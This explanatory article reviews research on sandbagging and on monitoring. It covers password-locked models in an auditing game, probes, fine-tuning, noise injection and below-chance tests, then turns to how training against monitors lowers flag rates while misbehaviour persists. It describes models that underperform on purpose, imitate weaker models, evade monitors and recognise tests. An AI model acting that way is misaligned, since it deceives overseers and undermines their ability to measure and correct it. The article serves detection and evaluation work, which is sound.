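When researchers build a model to underperform, evaluators can often restore its full score by training it on a single correct answer. Telling such a model apart from an honest one is much harder. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in an exercise with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, published in December 2025. Evaluators classified only one of five models correctly, or two when they were allowed to train the models.

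### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues set up the exercise as a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team chose the tests and prepared five models, some of them honest and the others trained to underperform on at least one test. The blue team had to estimate the probability that each model was underperforming.

The red team used password-locking to ensure that the underperforming models were hiding a real ability. A password-locked model does badly unless its prompt contains a particular string, and the rules required this string to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points. Honest models could score no more than 5 points below the models they came from, but the red team could give them odd habits to attract suspicion.

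The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest, but not with the other four. To win, it had to put the probability of deliberate underperformance at 90% or more for every underperforming model and at 50% or less for every honest one, and support its accusations with clear evidence. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read answers, change prompts and use activation probes. In the second it had 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

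| Model | What the red team did | Underperforms? | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | trained Llama 70B to imitate Llama 8B | yes, on several tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | trained Llama 70B to fail at hacking tasks and overuse double negatives | yes, on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | trained it to overuse double negatives | no | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | trained it to switch languages now and then | no | 91% | 49% |
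| Yew | padded Llama 8B with layers that do nothing | no | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the blue team had judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar as the one model fit for deployment. Training the models led the team to correct its estimates for Cedar and Maple, but also to switch to the wrong answer on Oak. The winning conditions encouraged extreme probabilities, so the figures probably overstate the team's confidence.

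### Mistakes copied from a weaker model

Cedar's answers did not reveal that it was underperforming, because its mistakes resembled those of a real, weaker model. The red team had trained it to match the probabilities that Llama 8B assigns to each next token. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar listed the trombones as a single item and answered 8. Llama 8B made the same kind of mistake and answered 6.

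An earlier practice game shows how much this training method mattered. In that game, the red team trained a model called Tarun on answers from a model it had told to make mistakes. Tarun rounded to one decimal place when a task asked for two, and dropped the last row of a table for no reason. The blue team noticed such errors and estimated a 91% probability that Tarun was underperforming.

In the main game, the blue team often mistook ordinary weakness for deceit. Yew looked like a model with 73 billion parameters but performed like one with 8 billion because it actually had 8 billion. An automated agent that read Baobab's answers found its 49.9% score on science questions suspicious and suggested that the model might have aimed for a middling score. Baobab was honest, so the agent had raised a false alarm about near-threshold behaviour based on a single average.

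New prompts didn't help either. The blue team tried system prompts that included Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for unexpected improvements, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

### What the probes picked up

The activation probes gave the best evidence in the first phase. The blue team fitted them on true and false statements that each model had read after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly elevated across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. Cedar's scores fell when the researchers later supplied the password.

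The blue team didn't trust this result enough to act on it, partly because the probes also reacted to harmless habits. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had expected. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared when it used a larger, more varied set.

Oak's probe failed altogether, scoring no higher when Oak was underperforming than when Oak had the password. The blue team told Oak to underperform, found that the probe's scores did not rise, and so ignored the probe.

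The rules also barred the red team from training its models against these probes, which gave the probes an advantage that a monitor used in training would lack. Training against a probe can shift a model's activations, as the coding experiments with probe penalties showed.

A probe may also recognise only one cause of underperformance. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, fitted a detector to models that were hiding school science knowledge. The detector also worked almost perfectly on hidden hazardous knowledge, as long as the same kind of training had caused both. When they switched the cause between training and a prompt, the detector ranked an underperforming case above an honest one only 42% of the time on average, which is no better than guessing.

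### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem from the test. It then kept the version that improved most. This always raised Cedar's score above its score with the password.

Training would have worked on Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to do it on the hacking test. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration raised Oak's score on that test by 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so most of the gain from the demonstration did not come from removing the password lock.

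A gain in score doesn't prove that a model was holding back, because honest models can also improve. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still suspected it. The honest reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning puzzles. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

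The demonstration also has to come from a test on which the model is underperforming. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed broadly. Oak hid only its hacking ability, and training on puzzles or programming did nothing to restore it, which led the blue team to wrongly lower its estimate for Oak.

### Crossing the threshold

Cedar's scores show why a bunching test could miss this kind of underperformance:

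| Test | Llama 8B | Cedar | Cedar with password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 61% | 75% | 90% |
| Programming | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Hacking | 21% | 31% | 58% |
| Science questions | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 97% | 59% | 96% |

Suppose that a score of 50% on the hacking test triggers safeguards. Cedar can score at least 58% but would score 31%. If the developer lowered the threshold to 40%, Cedar would still score 31%, because its training tied its answers to a weaker model, not to any threshold. Its scores would therefore not cluster just below the threshold or shift when the threshold moved.

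Training on a demonstration before the test would take Cedar over either threshold. The developer would only need to know that Cedar could reach the score, not whether it had been holding back. An honest model's improvement also matters. If one example raises its score from 45% to 55%, anyone able to fine-tune the model could easily do the same, so the developer should probably apply the safeguards. The main precaution is to test on problems that the demonstration doesn't solve, since a memorised game of tic-tac-toe reveals little about ability.

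The result is less informative if the score stays below the threshold. In the game, the researchers could use the password to check that training had restored the model's full performance. A developer with an ordinary model has no password, so they can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's real ability or a failure of the training to restore it.

### Scores below chance

Some underperformance shows up as a score well below chance, such as GPT-4o-mini's 4% on arithmetic. Psychologists look for the same sign in patients who may be faking memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the idea to language models. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 attempts.

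This test can catch gross underperformance, but not a model that stays just below a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that deliberately scores 45% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

A test for below-chance accuracy may also miss underperformance by small models, because they don't pick out the wrong answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to fail favoured certain answer positions instead. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. A preference like this could reveal underperformance at any level of accuracy. But a model like Cedar, trained to copy another model's probabilities, would probably also copy that model's ordinary spread of answers across positions.

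### Adding noise to the weights

An earlier method needed no correct answers at all. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights and tested it again. They expected damage to make an honest model worse, but thought that it might disrupt a habit of underperforming before it destroyed the underlying ability. They tried about 100 noise levels with five sets of random numbers and calculated:

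improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise ÷ accuracy without noise

Ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14 for honest models and between 1.18 and 10.3 for underperforming models, most of which were following an instruction to do badly.

One of the models, Mistral Large, underperformed without such an instruction. It read a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well, and solved 20 of 30 maths problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note. In one of its wrong answers, the original model wrote that it had to stay below a threshold of 5%, but it scored 67% overall. It saw only one problem per run, so it could not steer its total towards the threshold.

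Later tests were less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tests where their locked models underperformed and 1.04 where they performed well, a difference too small to be useful. Across eleven password-locked models, Le and colleagues found that noise recovered 0% to 3% of the hidden performance, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Tice and colleagues had reported large gains on two password-locked models, so the result seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the lock.

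*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares noise with two methods that use correct examples. One puts five examples in the prompt, and the other uses a few for a light form of fine-tuning. The table gives each method's accuracy. The first four models were told to underperform, and the last two were password-locked.

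| Model | Noise | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 33% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 46% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 74% |
| Locked Mistral, base | 16% | 58% | 39% |
| Locked Mistral, instruct | 16% | 51% | 21% |

Fine-tuning usually beat noise by a wide margin, but it did poorly on the locked models. The examples came from a general knowledge test, whereas these models were built to hide hazardous knowledge, and this mismatch may have hurt fine-tuning as it did with Oak. With a threshold of 50%, both locked models would have scored below it after fine-tuning alone but above it with examples in the prompt. Evaluators should therefore try several methods and use the highest score.

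Evaluators should also repeat the fine-tuning, because a single unlucky run could leave a capable model far below a threshold. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen3's weights on four examples, its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points.

### Models that hold back on their own account

Researchers deliberately trained all the locked models to underperform, and a habit learned this way may be unusually easy to undo with a little more training. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons to underperform might resist. It could answer correctly whenever it recognised that it was in training and continue to underperform elsewhere. But such a model might have to work out in writing when and how to fail, which a reasoning monitor could detect. Cedar and Oak did not need to do this because the red team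 had directly trained them to underperform.

Some password-locked models already resist training. Le and colleagues hardened one by also scrambling its internal representations whenever the password was missing, and fine-tuning then recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. But such hardening doesn't always work. In tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, fine-tuning worked better on two similarly hardened models than on the ordinary locked ones.

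Correct demonstrations may also be unavailable. An ideal answer to an open-ended research project is hard to write, and training a reasoning model to copy another model's working could disrupt its own approach. Evaluators could instead use reinforcement learning to reward good results, but this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to restore performance in some models built to hold back, while training on correct examples succeeded.

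## What does a low flag rate show after training against the monitor?

A low flag rate is good evidence about a model only if the monitor would still catch whatever misbehaviour remains. Training against the monitor can make that less likely, because it reinforces the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor misses.

### The same clean record before and after training

Suppose a model is equally likely to be good, in which case it never misbehaves, or bad, in which case it misbehaves on 10% of its outputs. A developer samples 100 outputs, and the monitor flags none of them. If the monitor has no false positives, a good model always gets this result. For a bad model, the probability is:

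P(no flags) = (1 − 0.10 × true positive rate)^100

If the monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour, each output from a bad model has an 8% chance of a flag, and the probability of no flags in 100 outputs is about 0.0002. A developer who sees no flags can therefore be nearly certain that the model is good. But if training has left only misbehaviour that the monitor catches 2% of the time, a bad model draws no flags in 100 outputs with probability 0.82. The chance that a model with no flags is good is then 1 ÷ (1 + 0.82), or 55%.

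| True positive rate for the remaining misbehaviour | Probability that a bad model draws no flags | Chance that the model is good |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 50% | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| 20% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.37 | 73% |
| 2% | 0.82 | 55% |

Sampling more outputs helps as long as the monitor still catches some misbehaviour. At a true positive rate of 2%, about 4,200 clean outputs would be as convincing as 100 at a rate of 80%. But the developer would have to know that the rate was still 2%. If there is an even chance that a bad model has learned misbehaviour that the monitor never catches, no number of clean outputs can raise the chance that the model is good above two thirds.

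Drawing no flags can be evidence that a model is bad. Suppose a good model never misbehaves, while a bad one misbehaves in 10% of its outputs. The monitor wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs but catches only 2% of the misbehaviour that remains after training, because the model disguises it well. Over 100 outputs, a good model has a 0.59% chance of drawing no flags and a bad one has a 0.81% chance. Seeing no flags therefore lowers the probability that the model is good from 50% to 42%.

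The true positive rate matters just as much when there are some flags. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different on a test that catches 60% of failures than on one that catches 99%. If we ignore false positives, the real failure rates are 5% and about 3%. If training had reduced the test's true positive rate to 5%, the same pass rate would mean the model failed 60% of the time.

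The developer therefore needs to measure the true positive rate again after training, using misbehaviour from the trained model. *Misalignment classifiers* explains why this is hard even before training against a monitor. The same wrong answer may be deception from one model and an honest mistake from another, so the text alone doesn't always show whether the monitor should have flagged it. Tampering with a scoring program is easier to label because it usually has no innocent explanation.

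### Training on a detector or saving it for the end

A developer can avoid some of this damage by keeping the detector out of training and using it only to accept or reject finished models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) illustrates the difference with a developer who has many ideas for training a model, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough for that model to pass.

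If the developer tries 100 ideas at random, on average 10 of the resulting models would be aligned and 90 misaligned, and 9 from each group would pass the test. If the developer discards every model that fails, each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, nearly every model will pass, but MacDermott expects the chance of alignment to stay at about 10%, because training would mostly make detectable misalignment undetectable.

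The benefit of validation depends on how likely the developer's ideas are to produce an aligned model and how well the test distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of models were aligned, and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. Validation is also expensive. In the main example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer would have to train five or six on average to get one that passes.

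*Validation* is also less informative when the developer's ideas tend to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that this is likely because the same community comes up with all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if ten models fail before one passes, the failures are evidence that none of the ideas work, and the passing model's chance of being aligned is only about 19%. A developer whose ideas were all bad would get a pass within ten attempts 65% of the time.

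Real developers also look at why a model failed, change the training and try again, and they may choose the model with the best score instead of the first to pass. This can overfit the models to the detector, although MacDermott notes that in ordinary machine learning it causes far less trouble than training on the validation data.

The reply also argues that training on a test can be the better choice, and uses Bayes' rule to show when:

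odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's example, 10% of models are aligned, which is odds of 1 to 9. When the test is used for validation, a pass multiplies those odds by 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose the developer trains on the test instead, and every model then passes. A pass is no longer evidence of alignment, but if training also raises the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model and doesn't have to discard any. If the share rises only to 20%, validation is much better. Training on a test may help most early on, before the model is capable enough to fake a pass.

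The lie-detector experiments produced either mostly honest models or models that lied undetected, depending on the detector's accuracy. The flag rate was low after training in both cases, so the developer couldn't have used it to tell which had happened.

### The dispute over training against monitors

Those who favour some training against monitors start from how developers already train models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay that collects arguments from both sides, points out that the main alignment methods reward outputs that a person or an AI judge approves of. Approval is an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, but the essay finds that current models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts. It quotes Neel Nanda, who worked on the coding experiments with probes and sees no fundamental reason to allow such training on outputs but forbid it on activations.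 Nanda adds that activations might show things that are hard to judge from behaviour, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

Opponents reply that training against a monitor removes evidence a developer needs to notice failure. The essay quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some better thoughts and some unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz would train only on a model's final output, and would use any tool that examines how the model produced that output only to detect misbehaviour. John Wentworth objects even to training on approval of outputs, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

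Bronson Schoen, who took part in the dispute over o3, replies to Nanda that training on activations may leave a developer with less to check than training on outputs. After training on outputs, a developer can still examine the model's reasoning and its activations. If a developer trains on activations and the misbehaviour disappears, there may be nothing else to examine. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the technique's critics.

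Nanda replies that activations can be read in many ways. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex one or a probe for a different concept might still work. A developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one afterwards. Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps or so during training, because the model might then lose any representation that probes can detect. The coding experiments partly support this view, since the activations drifted mainly near the layer with the penalised probe.

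How well current models behave is also disputed. The essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, who finds them fairly misaligned because they oversell incomplete work, play down problems and cheat on tasks. A judge who sees only a polished final answer would often miss these faults, so they are roughly what the opponents would predict. The essay acknowledges the faults and tentatively predicts that developers will be able to train them away without creating models that scheme in secret.

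Using several monitors at once might make evasion harder than good behaviour. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to argue that the flaw was harmless. Against both monitors, reasoning no longer raised the model's success rate. The essay also cites Josh Levy's objection to OpenAI's 2025 experiment on penalising suspicious reasoning. Its monitor could not see the model's actions, so the model only had to hide its intentions. Levy argued that a monitor that saw everything might have encouraged honest work.

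These are reasons to train against several different monitors rather than one, but the Anthropic result comes from a model from early 2025, and newer models have much more control over what they write in their reasoning. A developer who trains against every monitor also has none left to check the result. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sees value in iterating or even training against detectors, and expects more benefit if the detector is more robust.

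A developer can also respond to a flag without penalising the output. The essay suggests fixing the loophole that the model exploited, or having a judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms and then training the model on a principle that rules it out. Both approaches give the model less direct information about what triggers the monitor than a penalty would. But if the developer keeps making such changes until the flags stop, the monitor has still helped to shape the model, so the absence of flags is somewhat weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

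### What the remedies would reveal

Misbehaviour is easier to detect when its scores bunch just below the flagging threshold than when the original monitor gives it the lowest scores. The available checks therefore differ mainly in whether they would reveal misbehaviour with those lowest scores.

| Check after training | Scores bunched below the threshold | Floor scores, behaviour continues |
|---|---|---|
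| Lower threshold on the same monitor | likely to reveal it | no |
| Monitor never used in training | may reveal it | may reveal it |
| Closer review of random unflagged outputs | likely to reveal it if common | depends on the reviewer |
| Behavioural check | yes, if the test covers it | yes, if the test covers it |

A lower threshold is easy to try, because the developer already has the scores. It would have caught many of the lies in the lie-detector study, but it wouldn't catch hacks that score zero, as they did in the experiments on early commitment to an answer.

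A monitor kept out of training is more useful, but it may share the weaknesses of the one used in training. In the coding experiments, judges kept out of training lost about three quarters as much accuracy as the judge used in training. If true positive rates fell in the same proportion, a drop from 80% to 2% for the monitor used in training would mean a drop from 80% to about 22% for the unused one. In the example of 100 clean outputs, the unused monitor would still raise the chance that the model is good from 50% to 90%. If a bad model misbehaved on only 1% of its outputs, the chance would rise only to 55%. Developers could measure how far monitors share weaknesses by training against one and testing how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

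Random review doesn't depend on the monitor's score. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its activation probes don't flag to a more thorough AI reviewer, as NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company does this because it is still finding out whether the probes catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. Suppose 1% of 10,000 unflagged outputs are bad and the reviewer recognises 80% of the bad outputs it sees. Reviewing a random 5% would then have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only one of the 10,000 outputs is bad, the chance falls to 4%, so this check works much better for frequent misbehaviour than for rare, serious acts.

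Keeping a threshold secret or changing it may affect where scores cluster, but the developer still needs one of the other checks to find out whether a finished model is hiding misbehaviour.

Behavioural checks restore the most evidence where they are possible. If hidden tests catch 90% of tampering, a model that tampers with 10% of its programs has only a 0.00008 probability of passing the tests on 100 programs, whatever it has learned about the monitor. However, many kinds of misconduct have no equivalent of a hidden test. The results must also stay out of the reward, or the check becomes another monitor that the model is trained against.

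A model may also behave differently if it recognises the check as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema's post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction isn't obvious: in a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use.

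### What developers do in 2026

OpenAI trains against some signs of misbehaviour and tries to keep others out of the reward. In August, it said it was improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning. Its September guidelines say graders should penalise attempts to exploit a training environment but should not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026).

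OpenAI also tracks how many flags its monitors raise during training, and uses the flags to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is closer to validation than to training on the monitor, though repeatedly changing a run in response to them would bring back some of the selection problem. NDTV Profit reports that activity from frontier reinforcement learning runs skips the activation probes and goes straight to an AI reviewer, which reads the model's reasoning and actions.

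OpenAI's other checks include automated auditors, which change tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour and adapt each new attempt to the model's last response. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also evaluates, during training and before deployment, how well monitors can read a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and warns that finding no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

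Anthropic uses a similar combination. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, it expects that most misalignment learned after pretraining would show some signs, so that training would penalise it or monitors would detect it. The company also audits the model's alignment, monitors its use, and argues from experience that earlier models would have shown warning signs if they had been pursuing dangerous aims. It gives that last argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than usual. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) likewise treats past models, the training process and the alignment assessment as separate lines of evidence. One limitation it lists is that a model might recognise a test without evaluators noticing.

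Developers haven't always kept their monitoring evidence separate from the reward. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, as Redwood Research recounts in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). OpenAI also accidentally graded reasoning while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, with a grader that scored 1.5% of the training samples.

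Outside organisations have begun to examine such claims. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

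A steady average score does not rule out a change in rare behaviour. OpenAI had found that showing the grader the model's reasoning did not measurably change the grader's scores, and that monitorability, by OpenAI's measure, stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) largely agrees with OpenAI's conclusion, but describes a case that would fit the same evidence. If the model mentioned power-seeking aims in 0.1% of the affected samples, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the aims without visibly changing its average monitorability.

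OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's investigation had removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models, and estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accidental grading had suppressed worrying reasoning.
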